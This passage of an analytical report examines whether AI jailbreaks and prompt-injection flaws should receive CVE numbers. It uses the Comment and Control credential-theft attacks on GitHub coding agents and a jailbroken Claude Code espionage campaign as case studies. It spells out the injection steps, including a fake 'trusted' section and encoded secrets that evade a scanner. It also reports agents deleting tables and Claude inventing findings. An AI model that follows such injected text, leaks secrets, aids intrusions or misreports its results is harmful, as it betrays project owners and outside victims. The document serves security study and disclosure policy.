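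A CVE record is supposed to help people work out whether their version of a product is affected, but a chat service can change without its users noticing. In August 2024, members of the CVE Board (2024), which governs the program, discussed how to handle AI services that are updated daily or more often, but they had no answer yet. CERT/CC's machine-readable record of Time Bandit, in a version dated July 2026, lists no products and identifies the problem only by CERT/CC's own number.

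### Models or applications?

The CVE Program has been working on its position on AI for more than two years. By August 2024 it had published the first blog post in a planned series, and an informal group was considering questions such as whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability. On 8 January 2025, three weeks before CERT/CC published the Time Bandit note, the CVE Board (2025) heard that its AI working group was still clarifying when AI-related flaws should get CVE numbers.

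By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the CVE Board's minutes, it focused on problems such as prompt injection and malicious code that runs when software loads a model file. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits, a distinction that the word "jailbreak" tends to blur.

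NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a stronger version of the same argument. NVIDIA says that when a jailbreak works, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the application is at fault for not detecting or limiting the hostile request. It compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query passed on by a website. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models deliberately sabotaged during training.

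The database comparison only partly works. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and nobody designs a database to do that, so a model that complies has failed at something it was trained to do. NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the part about security policy.

Even if NVIDIA is right that vulnerabilities lie in applications rather than models, CERT/CC's notes could still describe vulnerabilities, because they cover applications such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which combine a model with filters, search and other software. NVIDIA's better argument against the April note is that a CVE should help people find and fix a problem in a particular product. Customers can fix very little with an entry reporting that similar wording can bypass the safeguards of many chat services.

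In 2026 the CVE Program has focused heavily on AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software. More than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026). Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws their models discover. Neither the pilot nor the revised rules specify whether a refusal bypass can be a vulnerability.

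### Changing the disclosure process instead

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute proposed adapting disclosure practice to cover bypasses of AI safeguards. This is a more modest step than CERT/CC's, because a company can receive and act on reports of bypasses without agreeing that every bypass is a vulnerability.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues for a separate process because many serious complaints about AI, such as reports of bias, may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. It also points out that problems in machine-learning models have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. By that standard, CERT/CC's notes would be more useful if they gave success rates. "Several times in a row" shows that Time Bandit could be repeated, but it doesn't let readers check how much OpenAI's mitigation helped.

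The April note is a good argument for having a coordinator, whatever the process is called. Kuszmar and Liddle's techniques worked on the products of seven or eight competing companies, and a report to one company's bounty program would not necessarily have reached the others. CERT/CC could contact each company separately and publish once for all of them, although X, which it notified last, had little more than two weeks to respond.

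## Comment and Control: bounties paid, no CVE issued

The jailbreaks that CERT/CC published produced only text. In Comment and Control, strangers could steal access keys from software projects by writing to the projects' AI agents. The three companies that make the agents paid for the reports, but none had issued a CVE number or a public advisory when the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed the attack on 15 April 2026. Guan had worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

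### How the attack worked

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A service called GitHub Actions can then automatically start a job on a temporary computer called the runner. Many projects use an AI agent in these jobs to sort issues or review changes. The runner holds the project's secrets, such as its key for the AI model and a token that gives access to the project on GitHub.

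Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes the same sequence in three products:

1. An outsider writes instructions for an AI model in an issue, a comment or the title of a pull request.
2. The agent starts, and ordinary software adds the outsider's text to the model's prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and runs a command that reveals secrets on the runner.
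4. The agent posts the result on GitHub, where the outsider can read it.

The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the usual term for the servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. In this attack they need no such server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen data. The attacker can then hide the attack by restoring an innocent title, closing the pull request and deleting the agent's message (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*).

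Guan found the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security problems in pull requests. Its code copied the pull request's title into the prompt and didn't limit which tools Claude could use. Claude ran commands an attacker put in the title and reported the output as a security finding. In Google's Gemini CLI Action, the researchers added a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue, and Gemini posted its own access key in a comment.

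GitHub Copilot Agent was harder to attack. Someone on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, so the researchers hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. GitHub had also put three controls around the model. A filter removed secrets from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, but it did not cover other programs on the same machine. A scanner checked Copilot's work for secrets before publication, but it missed encoded ones. A firewall restricted Copilot's connections, but it allowed traffic to GitHub. Copilot published four credentials in a proposed code change.

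Not every project with one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. Guan notes that some projects override this default but does not estimate how many.

Attackers had already used a similar method. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February, attackers hijacked the Claude agent that sorted issues for Cline, a coding assistant, by putting instructions in an issue title. They stole a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. That version only installed another AI agent, which was harmless, but the attackers could have used the same token to distribute malware.

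### Whose instructions the agents followed

Comment and Control is indirect prompt injection, not a user's jailbreak. The agents worked for the projects' owners, and the attacker was an outsider whose words they should have treated as material to review. In version (d) of the refund agent, a stranger's message likewise steers an agent that is serving someone else.

Guan distinguishes the attack from classic indirect injection, where the attacker plants text and waits for a victim to ask an assistant to read it. Here, opening an issue can start the agent immediately, which makes the attack more dangerous, but the instructions still arrive in material the agent reads. Under Microsoft's severity table, the versions that need no action from the victim would be Critical because they extract another user's data.

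Some of these attacks also have to get past a refusal. The fake section in the Gemini attack overrode the model's safety instructions. Microsoft (2026) later found a related flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general Anthropic tool that can also edit code. Its researchers had to disguise their request because Claude would probably have refused to print a recognisable key, and they listed both prompt injection and jailbreaking among their techniques. Mia and colleagues would presumably also call this a jailbreak, since they count an injection as one if it gets past an explicit safety policy. A vendor that accepted reports of injections but excluded jailbreaks would have to decide which label fitted. Under the impact criterion the label makes no difference, because a stranger gets the project's secrets either way.

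Refusals sometimes protect a project. The Hacker News also describes an automated attacker that probed many GitHub projects in late February. When it tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based reviewer, Claude recognised the attempt and refused.

### What the companies did

Guan first reported the Claude flaw in October 2025, demonstrating it with harmless commands. Anthropic asked whether he could steal something more sensitive. After he showed that he could, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score slightly and paid him in November.

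GitHub initially closed the Copilot report, calling the behaviour a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then examined Copilot's published code and showed that it contained a filter designed to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid a bounty in March 2026, still describing the problem as an architectural limitation it had already identified.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub (owned by Microsoft) |
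|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| Severity rating | Critical: CVSS 9.3, later 9.4 | None reported | None reported |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Change | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | None specified; GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions |
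| CVE number | None | None | None |
| Public advisory | None | None | None |

The payments had little to do with severity. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored at 9.4, but in a later case it paid $4,800 for flaws it scored at 7.8.

The changes were also narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said Google's new instructions left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic had blocked one command instead of limiting Claude to the tools a reviewer needs. Guan did not try to fully bypass the new version, but he pointed out that a different command would reveal the same information.

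His main complaint was that the companies had not told their users. Projects can "pin" a tool, which means they keep using one version until someone changes the setting. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and that, without an advisory, they "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack". Even projects that receive the fix automatically may need a warning, because a software update does not cancel a stolen key.

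### The companies' side

None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons have to come from what they told Guan and from their documentation.

Anthropic told Guan that its tool, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The tool's instructions repeat the warning, limit its use to trusted pull requests, and recommend a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributions before any job runs. For Claude Code in general, Anthropic holds users responsible for reviewing the code and commands that Claude proposes. On this view, a project that lets the tool read strangers' pull requests has misconfigured it. Spring and colleagues observed that mistakes in one organisation's configuration often get no CVE number.

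This is a reasonable defence for a tool with a clear warning, but Anthropic updated the warning after Guan's report, so earlier users may not have seen it in its present form. The restriction also conflicts with the product's purpose, since pull requests from strangers most need a security review.

Vendors made configuration mistakes too. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found that one of Anthropic's own projects let anybody trigger a Claude agent, through a setting that Anthropic's security documentation called risky. Anthropic's official example used the same setting, and many projects had copied it. In August 2026 the security company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Novee found the flaws in the companies' own projects, which were running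 the default settings.

A more practical difficulty is that Anthropic had published no numbered releases of the Security Reviewer, so it could not have named a safe version in an advisory. Most users would have received the change automatically, because the setup instructions have each project fetch the latest code. Anthropic could still have named the specific code change, which Guan identifies, and told anyone with an older copy to update. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so customers have no version to update. Microsoft nevertheless issued a CVE number for EchoLeak, which it also fixed on its own servers.

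GitHub's description of the flaw as a known limitation is the least convincing of these defences. GitHub had written a filter to keep secrets away from the commands Copilot ran, and Guan found a gap in it. Even someone who counts only code defects as vulnerabilities could count the gap as one. GitHub may well have known about it, and it may have been hard to close, but it would still be a defect.

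### Flaws in related tools that did get CVE numbers

Between June and July 2026, the CVE Program published records for at least three flaws in Anthropic's and Google's coding agents.

CVE-2026-54316 concerns Claude Code, the coding agent on which Anthropic's GitHub tools are built. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June, Anthropic had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload AI models, for Claude's web-fetching tool. An attacker who got instructions into Claude's context could therefore make it request files from the attacker's own Hugging Face pages without a permission prompt. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so the attacker could use the counts to extract files or secrets. The flaw scored 6.0, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

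CVE-2026-12537 concerns Gemini CLI, the program inside Google's GitHub tool. In automated jobs, it trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. An outsider could therefore submit a malicious settings file and run code on the machine before Gemini's sandbox started. Google gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 in the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), published on 24 June.

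Google had published its advisory two months earlier, on 24 April. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had no CVE number at that time. The advisory, reproduced in the GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), also covers a second flaw. In a mode that approves actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so a project that allowed one harmless command in effect allowed every command. Google warned that an attacker could exploit this through prompt injection. The CVE description mentions only the settings file but links to the full advisory.

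The closest comparison with Guan's Claude finding is CVE-2026-47751, in Claude Code GitHub Action. An outsider could put a malicious configuration file in a pull request, and when Claude started work on it, the file could run code and steal the project's secrets. According to the CVE Program (2026), Anthropic fixed this by restoring the configuration from the project's own branch before Claude runs. In its advisory, in the GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Action* (2026), Anthropic tells users who pinned an older version to update and says everyone else already has the fix. Guan wanted this kind of notice for the Security Reviewer.

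Two further flaws in Claude Code GitHub Action complicate the comparison. RyotaK found that the action accepted instructions from any account that looked like an automated GitHub app, although anyone can register such an app. Combined with an injection, this would have let an attacker take over a project, including Anthropic's own, and spread malicious code to every project that used the action. RyotaK tested the attack only on his own projects, and Anthropic fixed the check within four days. Microsoft found that Claude's file-reading tool was not covered by the protection that kept secrets from Claude's commands. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files six days after the report. Neither RyotaK nor Microsoft gives a CVE number for these flaws, though one may exist elsewhere.

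| Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Change | CVSS | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control in Claude Code Security Review | The project's secrets | Blocked one command | 9.4 | None |
| Configuration file in Claude Code GitHub Action | Code execution and the project's secrets | Restored trusted configuration | 5.3 | CVE-2026-47751 |
| Approved website in Claude Code | Files and secrets that Claude can read | Fixed in a numbered version | 6.0 | CVE-2026-54316 |
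| Settings file in Gemini CLI | Code execution on the machine | Required explicit trust in the folder | 10.0 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| App check in Claude Code GitHub Action | Control of the project | Blocked apps by default | 7.8 | None given by RyotaK |
| File reading in Claude Code GitHub Action | The key for the AI model, possibly other secrets | Blocked sensitive files | Not given | None given by Microsoft |

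### Did a discrete fix decide who got a number?

Severity did not decide which flaws got a CVE number. The Comment and Control flaw in Anthropic's tool scored 9.4 and got none, while flaws that scored 5.3 and 6.0 did. The scores are only roughly comparable, partly because Guan does not say which version of CVSS he used. The 5.3 score is also based on low harm to the tool itself and high harm to connected systems, so it understates what a project could lose. But the damage was much the same in all three cases, since an outsider could obtain secrets.

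Prompt injection did not rule out a CVE number either. Reliably exploiting CVE-2026-54316 required getting untrusted text into Claude's context. However, the record classifies the flaw mainly as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs, and treats the model following that text as a condition of the attack.

In all three cases that received CVEs, a specific component outside the model had failed, and the vendor could change it and name the first safe version. The best evidence that this affected whether a CVE was issued is how Google responded to two flaws in its Gemini coding tools, which have numbered releases. After Comment and Control, Google changed the wording of a prompt and published nothing. After the settings-file flaw, it changed the code, published an advisory and later assigned a CVE. The settings-file flaw was also more serious, because it gave the attacker control of the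 machine before the sandbox started, so its greater impact may partly explain the different response.

A policy change after the April publicity is a less likely explanation, at least for Anthropic. In August 2025, two months before Guan reported Comment and Control, Anthropic had already published an advisory for CVE-2025-55284, which also involved an overly permissive list in Claude Code.

A dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, followed a similar pattern. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, describes researchers who repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix a design flaw in the protocol. Anthropic replied that the design worked as intended. Individual tools that used the protocol and could be patched had meanwhile received ten CVE numbers for high and critical flaws, but the shared design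 had received none.

But the discrete-fix explanation has a weakness, because whether a flaw has a discrete fix depends partly on which repair the vendor chooses. Anthropic could have repaired the Security Reviewer without making Claude any harder to fool, by giving it only the tools and secrets it needed. That would have been a specific software change, like the fixes for flaws that received CVE numbers elsewhere. Anthropic instead blocked a single command. A vendor that chooses a weak repair should not have less to disclose as a result.

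If RyotaK's and Microsoft's findings really have no CVE numbers, a discrete fix isn't enough for a finding to get one. In the handful of cases so far, whether a discrete fix exists predicts whether a finding gets a CVE number better than severity does, but no vendor has stated this as a rule. Such a rule would also conflict with the CVE Program's own rules, under which a number should not depend on whether a fix exists.

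### Why the model itself is hard to fix

People want a discrete fix partly because of their experience with SQL injection. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions apart from data.

A developer can label an outsider's text as untrusted, but the label is just more text in the prompt. The model may give it too little weight, or the outsider may write a competing label, as the researchers did when they added a fake trusted section for Gemini. Training makes such tricks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection and attacks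 that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Guan concludes that the injection is not a software bug, since the agent has to read such text to do its job. He compares it to phishing, which still works after decades of defences because employees have to read messages from outside. That is a good argument against expecting a patch for the model, but it doesn't show that the leak isn't a vulnerability, because an employer can limit what a deceived employee can give away.

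Microsoft recommends such a limit under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent in an automated job should never combine access to untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a similar combination. If any one of the three is missing, an attacker may still mislead the model but cannot complete this kind of theft.

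The rule is hard to follow. RyotaK notes that Claude Code GitHub Action needs a key for Anthropic's models to run, so an agent that answers strangers' issues starts with all three. Software can keep the key out of the model's reach, and Anthropic added protection of this kind after RyotaK's reports. The flaw Microsoft found was a gap in that protection. RyotaK says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Conventional controls can enforce a separation that the model can't, but they have many defects too.

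### A different kind of record

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue that some dangerous arrangements will never fit the CVE system because no single product is defective. They work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents and could benefit if companies started tracking these problems.

Their main example involves three developers whose coding agents could reach the company's live databases. The developers had turned off the agents' approval step, and two of the agents deleted database tables during ordinary work. The tables were temporary and the developers had intended to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as a security incident. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from an important one.

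Salomon and colleagues call such a setup an "agentic posture vulnerability". It must meet four conditions:

- The setup lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to work that people routinely expect the agent to do.
- The agent can cause something consequential.
- That effect goes beyond what the agent was asked to do, lacks a necessary check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to reconstruct it.

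The company using the agent would keep a record of the problem, with an owner and a list of affected systems. The record would stay open until somebody reduced the agent's powers, added a check or formally accepted the risk. Salomon and colleagues insist that showing one dangerous command no longer works is not enough to close it, because the agent may cause the same harm in another way. By that standard, Anthropic's block on a single command would not have closed the record.

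The proposal fits Comment and Control fairly well. A review agent that reads strangers' text, holds secrets and can run any command has too much power for its job, regardless of what an attacker writes. The proposal also avoids the argument over whether the model has a bug. But the evidence for it is thin. Salomon and colleagues offer one anonymised example and several untested predictions, and they acknowledge that distinguishing their category from an ordinary security lapse is partly a matter of judgement.

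Such records would not replace CVE numbers, which Salomon and colleagues say product defects should still receive "when an affected product and fix exist". Anthropic's and Google's cases roughly fit that description. For Comment and Control, this arrangement would leave much of the work to the projects that used the agents. But a project can record an excessive power only if it knows the agent has it, and in Anthropic's tool the unrestricted commands came from the vendor's own code. A maintainer who had pinned an old copy would still have needed Anthropic to tell them about the problem.

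## The Claude Code espionage campaign: a jailbroken agent turned on outsiders by its own user

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers with working Claude Code accounts used the agent to break into other organisations. The victims didn't need to be Anthropic's customers or to have used an AI agent at all. The attackers were the agent's own users, unlike those in Comment and Control, who took over agents that were working for somebody else.

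### What Claude did for the group

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

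Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks. The operators got past this training by misrepresenting their purpose. Anthropic calls this jailbreaking in a shorter post with the same title. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to the group. In one example, a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

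Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which at the peak often reached several per second. People still chose the targets and made the critical decisions, perhaps four to six in each campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to attack.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

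Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect attacks earlier. Neither of its write-ups of the campaign mentions a CVE number or a security advisory.

### Doubts about the report

Some security specialists were unconvinced by Anthropic's report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* also reports the complaint that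 Anthropic had played down the human contribution, and that AI had merely sped up a familiar kind of attack.

The missing indicators are a serious gap, because without them outsiders cannot check the number of intrusions or Claude's share of the work. Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, and it had a commercial interest in the story, since it went on to recommend AI for defence. But Claude's exact share makes little difference to how the bypass is classified, because the bypass would still have helped the group break in if Claude had done half the work instead of 90%.

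The complaint that the methods were familiar matters more. According to Anthropic, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for testing network security and wrote little malware of its own. A well-funded group might have managed the same intrusions with more people and time. If so, the jailbreak saved the attackers labour but didn't give them a new ability.

### Whose security has to suffer?

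The campaign is harder to judge by the impact criterion than it first appears, because the criterion doesn't specify whose security must suffer. The attackers got past a refusal, the agent used tools, and several organisations lost confidential data, so this was more than a content jailbreak. In the earlier cases, it hardly mattered whose security suffered, because the harm fell on those who ran or used the agent. The refund agent's shop lost its own money, EchoLeak exposed a Copilot customer's mail, and Comment and Control exposed the secrets of projects that ran the agents. GTG-1002 took data from outside organisations but left Anthropic's servers and its other customers' accounts as safe as before.

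An older wording of the CVE Program's definition required harm to the "affected component", which could exclude damage elsewhere. Ordinary security practice is less strict, as the CVSS scope entry and the spam-forwarding mail server example show. Harm to outsiders therefore doesn't rule out a vulnerability. However, unlike the spammer, GTG-1002 had accounts that let it use the system.

Cause is harder to assign than location. Claude got into the victims' networks through existing weaknesses, which were vulnerabilities by any definition. One attack can exploit flaws in several products. SearchLeak chained three flaws and would have failed if any of them had been missing. GTG-1002 also needed a way into each network, but it might have been able to replace Claude with another model or with skilled people.

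Under the criterion, a bypass must "let" an attacker cause harm, but it is unclear whether this covers harm the attacker could have caused more slowly without the bypass. One way to deal with this is to grade a bypass by what it adds to an attacker's abilities, as in the later case of Claude Fable 5.

The impact criterion also has trouble with models that don't refuse. Suppose another company's agent helps with intrusions whenever a user asks. The victims lose the same data, but there is no jailbreak to call a vulnerability because users have no refusal to bypass. Anthropic would then have a vulnerability on record, and the other company would not, because Anthropic tried to prevent the harm. One could answer that the other company made a dangerous design decision, which CERT/CC's definition covers. That seems fair, but the argument is then about how much protection a vendor owes to people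 who never use its product, and no longer about the bypass.

### Where the vendors' rules would place it

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI wrote their rules mainly for reports from researchers, while Anthropic discovered this campaign through its own monitoring. To compare the rules, suppose a researcher gets each company's coding agent to break into a test network in the same way and reports it.

| Company | Closest rule | Likely result | Main complication |
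|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Malicious uses", one of its content-related issues | No rating on its security severity scale | The harm came from actions, not from text |
| Google | Exclusion of jailbreaks | No reward; a report through product feedback | The description of a rogue action also fits, if read literally |
| OpenAI | Any other potentially harmful action by an agent | Safety Bug Bounty, up to $7,500 | General jailbreaks are out of scope, and the issue must have a clear remedy |

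The victims didn't have to click on anything, so Microsoft's table would rate the bypass Critical if "another user" meant anyone whose data an attacker could reach. The examples in Microsoft's rules suggest that the term means only a user of the same Microsoft service. Microsoft also rejected John Russell's reports partly because the problems he reported affected only his own session. By that reasoning, GTG-1002 also stayed within its own sessions, even though the tools it ran there reached other companies' networks. The content category "malicious uses" fits better, since Claude greatly reduced the effort the group needed.

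Google's rules are the hardest to apply. Claude created accounts through which the group could return, which fits Google's description of a rogue action. That description doesn't require the victim to be a Google customer. But in Google's examples, an attacker's text takes over an assistant that serves the victim, whereas Claude was working for the attackers. Google's 2023 criteria also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, so the group's reliance on open-source tools would give Google a reason to refuse a report.

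OpenAI comes closest to accepting the report, because its rule on other harmful actions doesn't limit who the victim can be. Its exception for unlisted flaws is less useful here, because it requires harm to users and this campaign harmed outsiders. OpenAI could still reject the report as a general jailbreak, or because the researcher could not name a discrete fix.

### Do refusals hold once a model has tools?

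Anthropic hasn't published how often Claude refused the group before it complied, so the campaign can't show whether refusals are weaker in an agent than in a chat window. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024). It tested 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chat model and one for an agent that operates a web browser. For example, a request to draft a deceptive email became a request to write one to a particular person. The agents worked mostly on imitation websites. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as an agent, although the requests were direct and did not disguise the harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance rose from 1% to 22%.

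Agents read much more text than chat models, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether length alone weakened the refusals. They put a long web page before each chat request, and compliance rose noticeably only for Gemini. They suspected that developers had trained refusals mostly on short conversations, with few agent tasks. Some agents apologised and refused, then carried on with the task.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Kumar and colleagues counted an agent's attempts at harmful behaviour whether or not they succeeded. GPT-4o graded the results and made some errors. The agent versions also contained details that the chat versions lacked.

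Other agents from that year refused more often. In *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of requests and the largest Llama 3.1 model 88%. But once a jailbreak worked, agents were about as competent at harmful tasks as at harmless ones. GTG-1002 likewise got useful work from Claude after misleading it, even though Claude invented some results.

More recent agents are much better at refusing plain malicious requests. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. In one of their two set-ups, the user is the attacker and turns the agent against other people or systems, as GTG-1002 did. Software then checks whether the harm happened, for instance whether a payment went through. Almost all the agents refused when the researchers stated the malicious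 goals openly.

Other tests used disguised requests, with an automated system refining the attacks. On 1,878 tasks in which the user was the attacker, the success rate ranged from 26.9% for Claude Code to 59.6% for an agent running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code's rate varied widely by subject, from 4% in travel to 57% in programming and 75% in medical services.

These results show that an agent can refuse nearly every openly harmful request and still often comply when an attacker hides the purpose, as GTG-1002 did. The percentages don't give an ordinary attacker's odds of success, because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked on a different agent. Anthropic has also replaced the Claude model they tested.

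Mia and colleagues examined the problem more broadly in September 2026. They searched the literature from 2022 onwards, found 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences, and kept 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. They then built one agent and tested 16 defences on it, using two small models to write the final responses. Without any added defence, fewer than 4% of plainly harmful requests succeeded with either model. Nine jailbreak attacks, each tried on 50 requests with one of the models, raised the average success rate to 34%. The most effective attack reached 76%.

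A separate test examined the agent's plans as well as its final responses. An attack on its planning raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, but only 11.5% of final responses were harmful, slightly fewer than without the attack. One defence eliminated harmful final responses, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe.

But under the same attack, the share of unsafe tool interactions fell from 75% to 68%, so the test doesn't show that worse plans led to worse actions. Mia and colleagues also didn't give the same requests to both a chat model and an agent, so their results can't update the 2024 comparison.

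*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training doesn't fully carry over when the model is used as an agent. It also found that agents built for offensive security get their power more from the surrounding software than from the model, which often refuses the same task when asked directly. A vendor therefore can't assume that refusals it measured in chat will protect outsiders from its agent.

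### Misuse, a failed safeguard or excess authority?

Anthropic responded mainly as if the campaign were misuse, much as a hosting company closes the account and tells the victims when a customer attacks others from a rented server. The label GTG-1002 identifies the people responsible, not the weakness they used. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, files Anthropic's report under that label. It also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse with 37 labels of this kind, so Anthropic seems to use them routinely.

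Banning an account stops everything an attacker is doing through it, including steps that look innocent. Monitoring can also reveal a pattern that Claude would miss in a single conversation. In this campaign, however, the sustained activity triggered detection only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. A ban also leaves the bypass available to the next group, and a developer has no accounts to ban when people run its model on their own computers.

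A different view is that the vulnerability was in Anthropic's safeguard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute took a similar approach in their disclosure proposal, *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies thought bounties for bypasses could be useful, just as disclosure makes ordinary software more secure. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for running such programmes.

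Anthropic's improvements to its classifiers support this view, because the company changed a particular component after an attack had got past it. Engineers could test the new version against the old one, and experiments like those of Chen and colleagues show how to measure the difference. But safeguards fail often. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes tests in which the AI Security Institute found some form of bypass in every system it examined. Customers would learn nothing new from a record stating only that a safeguard can fail, so a useful record would have to identify the safeguard, the kind of harm it let through and how well the repair worked.

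It is also unclear what the safeguard should have done. Security companies break into networks with the owners' permission, and they may ask Claude for the same help as attackers do. Claude can't tell from a conversation who owns a network. Refusing all such work would stop attackers and defenders alike, and two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested failed in this way, blocking every request, harmful or harmless. As with the vetted virus laboratories, the case for a vulnerability would be stronger if Anthropic had reserved intrusion work for customers it had checked, because a refusal that depends on the user's honesty is much weaker protection.

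The narrowest view is that a bypass is a vulnerability only if the agent exceeds the user's own authority. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. The refund agent in version (b) could issue refunds and the customer could not, so the customer gained a power by persuading it. GTG-1002 gained no such power from Claude, which had no more right to enter the victims' networks than the group did. Claude supplied skill and speed, but the passwords came from the victims.

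This comparison depends on measuring authority within the vendor's system. In the victims' networks, Claude plainly did things the group had no authority to do, but so would any hacking tool, and people don't call a password cracker vulnerable because a thief has used it. On the narrow view, Claude Code had no security vulnerability here. It would have had one if the group had persuaded Claude to open another customer's files using access that only Anthropic's software had.

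The authority test is the most convincing way to decide whether the agent itself had a vulnerability in the usual sense. It explains why the lie to the refund agent and the lie to Claude deserve different answers, even though both users were allowed to use the agents they deceived. But it is a poor guide to urgency. Neither an espionage campaign nor a tasteless joke gives the user new authority, so the test puts them in the same class. A vendor that adopted the test would need another way to record and repair safeguard failures that harm outsiders, who have no account with the vendor and usually cannot tell which agent was involved.

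## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak graded by what it adds to an attacker's abilities

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to use export controls against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic, which makes the model, knew of no harm from the jailbreak. The company and the government disagreed mainly about how much the technique would help an attacker, and Anthropic later drafted a scale that grades jailbreaks by how much they help attackers. The espionage campaign had left open how to judge a bypass that helps attackers do something they might have managed anyway, and the scale bears on that question.

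### The recall and the return

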